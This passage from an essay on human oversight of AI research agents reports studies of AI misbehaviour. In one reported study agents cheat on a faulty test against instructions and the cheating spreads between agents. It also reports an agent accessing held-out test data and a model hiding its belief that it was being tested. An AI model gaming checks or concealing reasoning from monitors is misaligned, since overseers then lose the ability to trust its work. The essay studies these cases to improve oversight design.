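Becoming more suspicious doesn't solve this. In the art task, people who were better at resisting misleading advice also tended to benefit less from correct advice (correlation −0.42). Overseers can't rely on their own confidence either, since the autism clinicians' confidence didn't follow the system's accuracy.

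Expertise helps more. The very experienced radiologists kept more than twice as much of their accuracy as the inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, more training also strongly protected residents against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample was small. But the doctors who gain most from AI may be the least able to oversee it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions erased much of the improvement.

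### Cases where oversight worked

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. For example, AMIE might assume a patient's sex or report a feature of a heart scan that the record didn't mention. The cardiologists caught most of these hallucinations. With AMIE's help, they made fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred their assessments. They also found that AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination.

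The errors in this trial were unusually easy to catch. A cardiologist is trained to read scan reports and can check a claim about a scan against the report in a few seconds. The hospital's doctor can't check the agent's choice of comparison group this way. The cardiologists could also question the system before deciding, while Dratsch's radiologists had only a suggested category.

An overseer can be less accurate than the machine, as long as she makes different mistakes. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students using a model diagnosed more accurately than students alone or the model alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own and GPT-4o answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. An analysis of the answers ruled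 out the possibility that people were only copying the model and found that they were contributing information of their own.

A human overseer needs more than access to a good model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did well alone but didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The paper suggests that training in AI and more collaborative ways of working may bring larger benefits.

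One way to protect an overseer's independent contribution is to have her reach a view before she sees the AI's. Sterz and colleagues describe research in which making people think about a case first partly reduced the influence of the machine's answer, though people liked the system less. The hospital's statistician could write down which comparison he would make, and what would change his mind, before opening the agent's report.

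### Whether regular use erodes skill

If expertise protects overseers, it matters whether using AI erodes it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists who used such software. Their detection rate when working without it fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so another change over the same period, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the drop.

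*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study planned in advance to look for such an effect. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

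| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but the trial gave no clear evidence that people had learned from the software or, as some feared, lost skill by using it.

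There may still be a real loss when a result isn't significant. The fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. For all the Norwegian endoscopists together, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11). A loss as large as the earlier one therefore looks unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible. The two studies may not have counted quite the same thing, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

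Even a clear answer for colonoscopy might not apply to research. The software marks a spot on the screen, but the endoscopist still steers the instrument and looks. A researcher who hands an agent the whole analysis gives up much more practice. Nobody has run a trial like the Norwegian one on researchers who have let AI agents interpret their data for years.

### How AI can weaken an overseer's judgement

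An overseer can keep her skills and still lose some control over what she believes. In *Democracy, Epistemic Agency, and AI* (2022), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh describes three ways AI can reduce people's epistemic agency. He writes about citizens' political beliefs, but all three could also affect an overseer.

The first is manipulation, as when someone uses data about voters to target them with misleading messages. An agent's report can mislead its overseer even if nobody planned it, as with the write-ups in Epoch AI's study that left out repeated training runs. The second is the epistemic bubble, in which people stop encountering other sources and views. A doctor who checks the agent's conclusion only against the papers that the agent retrieved is in a small epistemic bubble. The third is that statistical information becomes the default kind of knowledge, so people trust their own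 experience less. If a nurse reports dizziness that isn't in the records, the team may believe the records.

Coeckelbergh's third route is the hardest to judge, because statistics often deserve more trust than experience. A doctor who remembers three patients doing well on the drug should defer to 10,000 records. The nurse's case is different because the records contain nothing about what she saw. The team weakens its agency when it treats a gap in the data as evidence that nothing happened.

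The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe a related danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024). They worry that scientists will produce more and understand less, without noticing. A scientist may think she understands a phenomenon because an AI model predicts it well. She may think she is exploring every testable hypothesis, when she is only exploring those that AI tools can test. Or she may think a tool is neutral, although it reflects the viewpoints of its makers and those in its training data.

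An illusion of understanding is worse for oversight than plain ignorance, because a doctor who knows she doesn't understand a report can ask for help. Their argument is mainly about what could happen, and even without AI, people often think they understand things more deeply than they do. But the illusion is easy to test for by asking the doctor to explain the finding before she signs.

*When Trust is Zero Sum* (Malone, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses how organisations treat experts who keep their jobs but have to consult an AI system, defer to it or reach agreement with it before they act. If an expert's recommendation goes ahead only when the system agrees, the expert has a subordinate role, even if the employer says that the system only double-checks their work. Malone and colleagues call this an epistemic harm because it fails to recognise someone as a competent expert who can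 decide and be accountable for the decision. The harm may also fall unevenly, for instance if a hospital lets doctors use their own discretion but makes nurses agree with the system.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such an expert has lost causal power, so the arrangement can damage oversight as well as dignity. Whether it wrongs her is less clear. Hospitals already make surgeons follow checklists and get second opinions, and few people think this insults them. The complaint is strongest when the expert is more reliable than the system or knows something it doesn't, such as what a patient wants.

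As a remedy, Malone and colleagues propose *adversarial collaboration*, in which the AI looks for counter-evidence and other explanations instead of making its own recommendation. The doctor makes the first judgement before the AI can influence her, then answers its objections over several rounds and makes the final decision. But Malone and colleagues accept that a more straightforward collaboration may be better when accuracy matters most, as in deciding whether a tumour is cancerous. Their main example of a case for protecting the human's role is a radio DJ choosing songs, so they don't offer a general reason to let a less accurate person decide when the stakes are high.

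### Depending on other people's expertise

One reply to these worries is that people have always relied on experts whose reasoning they couldn't check. John Hardwig argued this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which Marchal and colleagues cite in their work on artificial epistemic agents. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out or even fully assessed the experiment alone. Either each of them can know the result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Hardwig also thought it is often more rational to defer to an expert than to think a question through oneself.

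If he is right, an overseer doesn't give up her epistemic agency by relying on an AI system. The hospital's doctor already trusts the laboratory that measured her patients' blood and the statisticians who designed the standard tests. If she had to verify every step herself, she couldn't practise medicine, even without AI.

Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), complicates the comparison with AI. Hardwig argues that relying on a colleague is reasonable only if she is honest, competent and careful, and has a fair idea of the limits of her own competence. Scientists learn these things about one another from years of working together, from reputations and from the penalties for fraud. For an AI agent, the hospital would need other evidence, such as the agent's record on similar questions.

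The reply also leaves out the overseer's purpose. A patient can reasonably take a drug just because her doctor recommends it. But if the doctor approves the agent's finding only because the agent produced it, her approval gives nobody else a further reason to believe the finding. Depending on others is often unavoidable and doesn't prevent knowledge, but an overseer needs some grounds that don't come from the system she is overseeing. These needn't cover every step. A doctor who checks the agent's labels against twenty randomly chosen patients' files has such grounds, even if she takes its statistics on trust.

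### Seeing inside the model

An overseer could also get independent grounds by looking at what happens inside the model, as well as at what it writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that a team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of how a model's mechanisms produce its behaviour. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for problems that don't appear in what they write.

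Overseers may catch fewer problems in future by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, an overseer who reads an agent's entire log will have less epistemic access than she thinks.

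*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The activity at a given point is a long list of numbers, *h*. One copy of the model, *V*, writes a description of *h*, and another copy, *R*, tries to reconstruct *h* from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the difference between *h* and *R*(*V*(*h*)), which penalizes descriptions that leave out much of the information in *h*.

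Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the tool and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor who read only the model's answers would have missed this. The tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful to the model or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

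For the hospital, a reliable version could help show whether the agent's figure came from the patients' records or from papers in its training data. But a hospital that buys access to a commercial model usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, so the doctor would have to trust the developer's account. She can get some evidence without the developer's help by rerunning the agent on altered records. Her colleagues could test her similarly by slipping a faulty report into the pile she has to sign and seeing whether she sends it back.

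## Which decisions in research people should keep

Oversight takes time, and a hospital can't have a doctor check every step its AI agent takes, so it has to choose which decisions people will keep. The argument from epistemic agency suggests a simple rule: if a system isn't an epistemic agent, a person must decide.

### Calculators and junior doctors

A calculator isn't an epistemic agent on any account, but nobody asks a person to confirm its long division. The program that makes Lean's final check of a proof isn't an agent either, and mathematicians accept its result even when none of them has read the proof.

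A defender can reply that premise 4 covers only tasks that need an agent, and that arithmetic and proof-checking don't. This is fair, but the argument then depends on premise 2, that only an epistemic agent can interpret evidence. If premise 2 means that other systems interpret evidence badly, the case for human control depends on their performance and disappears if they become good enough. If it means that nothing a non-agent produces counts as interpretation, we still have to ask whether the job needs interpretation or only an output that is right often enough. For example, a hospital laboratory can let software release normal blood results without anyone looking at them. Even if the software interprets nothing, that alone is no reason to make a doctor read every result.

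A junior doctor weighs reasons, can tell when a case is beyond her ability and answers for her mistakes, so she is clearly an epistemic agent, but a senior doctor still has to approve many of her decisions. This is consistent with the argument that only epistemic agents should decide, because the argument doesn't imply that every agent may. It also shows that an AI system wouldn't earn the right to work unsupervised just by becoming an epistemic agent.

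A hospital supervises a trainee doctor because her record is short, some mistakes are permanent, a senior colleague will share the blame for them, and it wants her to learn. These reasons stop applying at different times for different tasks, so she can be allowed to stitch wounds alone long before she is allowed to choose a dose of chemotherapy. The same reasons can apply to an AI agent, whatever its philosophical status.

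### Six other grounds for human control

The reasons for supervising the junior doctor suggest six grounds for human control: how reliable the system is, how much effort a check takes, whether people can undo a mistake, whether the decision depends on values, who is responsible for errors, and whether people will continue to understand the work.

The first three fit into one calculation. Suppose the agent's result is wrong with probability *q*, using a wrong result does harm *L*, and people can later undo a share *r* of that harm. A check costs *k* and catches an error with probability *d*. If we ignore right answers that the checker spoils, the check is worth making when

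*q* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *k*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 80% of its errors. A mistake in a draft table might cost £2,000, but the team can avoid 90% of that by correcting the table later. Checking the table saves 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 × 0.1 = £8 on average, which isn't worth an hour of a statistician's time. A mistaken prescribing rule might do £500,000 of harm, and the hospital can undo only 20% of it. Checking the rule saves £16,000 on average, enough to pay for weeks of work.

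The formula has no term for epistemic agency, so the same checks would be worth making if the agent became an epistemic agent but kept making the same mistakes. If it became fully reliable, *q* would be zero and no check would be worth making.

But the hospital would also have to know that *q* was zero. A standard rule of thumb is that after *n* results in a row without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 300 correct results, it could therefore still be 1%, which may be too high for prescribing. Those results are also evidence only about questions of the same kind.

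| Ground for human control | If the system becomes fully reliable | If it becomes an epistemic agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes mistakes | Disappears | Stays, since agents make mistakes too |
| A check costs less than it saves | Disappears | Stays |
| A mistake would be hard to undo | Disappears | Stays |
| The decision depends on values | Stays | Stays |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Weaker, but people can still ask for reasons | Weaker, if institutions can hold the system to account |
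| People need to keep understanding the work | Stays | Stays |

Values remain a reason for people to keep some decisions, such as how much evidence to require, because patients' claim to a say doesn't depend on their being the best judges. A patient can be wrong about what is best for her and still have the right to refuse an operation. However, people needn't make every such decision case by case if they have settled in advance how bad each mistake would be.

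The need to preserve human understanding is a reason for people to do some of the research themselves, but it doesn't require them to have the final say. Jimenez and colleagues cite economic work on *knowledge collapse*, in which AI weakens people's incentive to learn things for themselves until society lacks the human knowledge it needs for deeper progress. People have given up many skills with little harm, such as extracting square roots by hand, partly because plenty of people still know what a square root is and when to use one. Similarly, a research community needs enough people who can analyse data themselves, and they have to do some of the analysis to stay in practice, but not everyone has to do it every time.

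Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, suggests that science graduates may need periods of work without AI agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

### Where existing systems place the person

In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI systems for research and found that the largest group asks people only to set a research question and judge the final output. A second group stops for comments between phases, a third lets people criticise a plan before the system carries it out, and only a handful let people interrupt at any time.

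HLER, a system for economics research, requires a researcher's decision near the start and end of each project (Zhu and Wang, 2026). One set of agents examines a dataset and proposes questions, and the researcher picks one. Other agents then run the analysis and write the paper, and the researcher decides whether to publish it. When the agents saw what the dataset contained before proposing questions, 69 of their 79 questions (87%) were feasible. Without that information, 34 of the same model's 82 questions (41%) were feasible, and its most common mistake was to propose variables that the dataset didn't contain. Of 14 runs, 12 produced a complete paper with no human help beyond the researcher's two decisions, at an average cost of $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees.

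HLER's gates are in sensible places if the reason for human control is values or answerability, since a person chooses what to study and what to publish. They do less to make the results reliable. Zhu and Wang mention research in which different teams studied the same question with the same data and got meaningfully different estimates because they modelled the data differently. In HLER, agents make those modelling choices between the gates. The researcher can object at the end, but only if she notices the choice in the finished paper. Since each paper costs about a dollar, she can also afford to produce far more of them than she has time to read.

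*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) involves a person more often. It divides research into branches that each test one hypothesis. The agents work on their own within a branch. Between branches, a scientist reviews their findings and selects, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. The system saves its code, data and reasoning at every step, so the scientist can return to an earlier point and continue from there.

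She can also question the record through an *audit agent*, which works separately from the agents doing the research. It can trace a claim to the analysis behind it or rerun that analysis. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into research records and found that the audit agent scored 96.5% at detecting them on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing by hand. Inserted errors may be easier to find than an agent's own, but the audits also caught a real error, in which a model had gained access to the data reserved for testing it. The researchers found the round where this happened, restored an earlier version, blocked the access and ran the work again.

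This design makes checks take less effort and mistakes easier to undo, which means a lower *k* and a higher *r* in the formula, so it justifies leaving more of the routine work to the agents. Expert steering also seems to help on some tasks, though it isn't necessary on all of them. On a task predicting the effects of changes to proteins, a run with an expert choosing hypotheses did better than one without. On another task, classifying variable stars, the system had no human steering and still beat a model built on features that experts had designed, with 86.2% accuracy against 83.6%.

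Another design lets the agent decide when to ask for help. This would save the most human time if agents knew when to ask. Emami and colleagues tested this design with an agent running GPT-5-mini on ten research tasks, each going from an idea to a written report.

| What the agent could do | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Could not ask | 0 | 0.39 |
| Could ask, with encouragement to do so | 1 | 0.36 |
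| Had to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

When the agent could choose whether to ask questions, it asked one across ten full projects. It tended to make assumptions instead, even when something it needed was unavailable. When it had to ask, it requested an assessment of its work in 71% of its questions and a correction in only 4%.

The software answered every question with an automatic message to carry on, so the falling score doesn't show that human help makes agents worse. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, although Emami and colleagues cite other work in which frontier models had trouble recognizing when to ask. The failure to ask is still worrying, because an agent that doesn't detect its uncertainty won't report it. Until agents get better at this, a hospital should set some stopping points in advance.

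### Checking as the new bottleneck

The choice of stopping points matters more as AI makes ideas easier to produce. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system. Google DeepMind reports that within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. But the team had also tested the idea during those years, which Co-Scientist didn't do. The essay argues that agents can produce many hypotheses, but testing them remains slow and expensive because cells still take time to grow.

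Scientists report the same pressure. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI output. Google employs most of the survey team and sells AI tools, but it has little reason to exaggerate a backlog.

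People still steer much of the work even in areas like software, where checking it takes relatively little effort. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the Google safety report behind that story, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

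The 88% counts changes in which a person took part, but that person might have been correcting an error, supplying a fact about the product or choosing between two acceptable designs. Only the corrections become unnecessary when the agent stops making errors, so the figure doesn't show which decisions people *should* keep.

The figure may also fall quickly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that by late November the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The evaluation group METR studied another company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing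 about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. The plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rule based on how much help agents need today will need frequent revision.

### Tasks that nobody can easily check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. Their view suggests dividing the work so that agents do what someone can verify and people concentrate on the rest.

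Much of the evidence fits the view that AI does better when results are easy to check than when a task is open-ended. Programs could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, whereas the agents that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of a human result when they had to invent a training method. But some open-ended tasks do have an answer, which takes a long time to check. Google DeepMind reports that when Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, he picked two candidates and its Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's candidates worked and neither of his did. This is one favourable case from the company that built the system, but it shows that AI can do well on a task before anyone can verify the result.

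No experiment could settle some research decisions, such as whether liver disease deserves the money more than kidney disease does. Better AI could take over much of the work on tasks that experiments can settle, and faster laboratories would help. The other decisions stay with people because they depend on values, so the difference between verifiable and open-ended work would still matter even if AI became equally good at both.

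Jimenez and colleagues want institutions to govern AI as an *epistemic actor* rather than a tool. Some of them built Denario, a group of cooperating agents that searches the literature, writes code, analyses data and tests hypotheses. In one demonstration, Denario identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect. The researchers accept that such systems aren't yet "AI scientists".

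A laboratory that thinks of its AI agent as an instrument may calibrate it once and then trust its results without examining the choices behind them. The agent's mistakes can also enter the literature and then the training data of later systems, where they do far more damage than a faulty thermometer would. Jimenez and colleagues therefore call for audit trails, explicit limits on what agents may do, and human checkpoints when agents can trigger physical experiments.

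These measures are sensible because agents can be unreliable, checking their work can take substantial resources, and some mistakes are hard to undo. A laboratory could adopt all these measures and still hold that its agent has no beliefs or reasons of its own. Jimenez and colleagues also leave people to decide which possibilities matter and to take responsibility for where research goes. Their position therefore allows a lot of human control, and it's a useful corrective to the assumption that only epistemic agents need governing.

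### AI systems as checkers

If human attention is scarce, AI systems could do more of the checking, as DiscoveryAgent's auditors do. A second check helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second also misses half of the errors that the first misses, 5% get past both. Copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors, and the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, in which models from different companies proposed similar hypotheses, suggests that using another company's model may not help much.

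Catching an error may also not stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents running GPT-5.6-Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone and 94% of the time when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

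Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it also cheated. They may have done so because the record contained a method that passed the test when every honest attempt failed.

Warnings from an honest agent and handing the work to a new agent both reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and only 2 after a second warning. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

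The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may be very different in medical research. A hospital still has reason to check what happens after its AI reviewer rejects an analysis. If the rejected version stays in the agents' shared notes, it should carry a clear warning, and a fresh agent should redo the work.

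### Dividing up the hospital's work

For the study of the drug and the kidneys, the six grounds support a division like this one.

| Step | Who decides | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to study this drug | The team, with suggestions from the agent | Values |
| Whether to ask about starting the drug or staying on it | The surgeons | Reliability, since they know what they plan to do |
| What counts as a complication | The agent proposes and a doctor approves | Values, since the cut-off favours one kind of mistake |
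| How to search papers, prepare data and run the statistics | The agent, with spot checks | Checks are cheap and mistakes are easy to undo |
| Which patients to compare | The statistician, with an AI auditor | Reliability, and mistakes are hard to spot later |
| How likely it is that the drug helps | The agent estimates and the statistician tests the estimate | Reliability |
| How much evidence to demand | The hospital, with its patients | Values |
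| Whether to recommend the drug | A named doctor | Answerability, and harm to patients is hard to undo |
| Whether to pause new prescriptions if problems appear | The agent can pause them, but only a doctor can resume them | A short pause is easier to undo than an injury |

The spot checks should cover the steps as well as the results. Liang and colleagues call it *procedural drift* when an agent departs from the agreed method but its final output looks successful. If the protocol excludes patients who had kidney disease before surgery, someone should open a few files and see whether the agent excluded them.

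The statistician should spend more time choosing the comparison group than on anything else in the analysis. A bad choice can produce a convincing figure, and rerunning the same code will reproduce it. He should make his own choice first, then answer the auditor's objections. If they still disagree, the report should include the disagreement, because the doctor who signs it needs to know how much depends on that choice.

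If the agent became fully reliable, and the hospital had good evidence of this, the statistician could hand over the comparison and stop testing the probability. The doctor would still sign, but she would be responsible for the decision to rely on the agent and for the values behind the recommendation. If the agent became an epistemic agent without becoming more reliable, the hospital would have little reason to change the table. But the hospital might have to consider whether the agent could share responsibility for the recommendation, and perhaps whether the agent had interests of its own.

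No single decision can maintain people's understanding, so the table doesn't cover it. The hospital could have its statisticians analyse one question a month from the raw records without the agent, then compare their results with the agent's. This would keep them in practice and add to the record of how often the agent is right.
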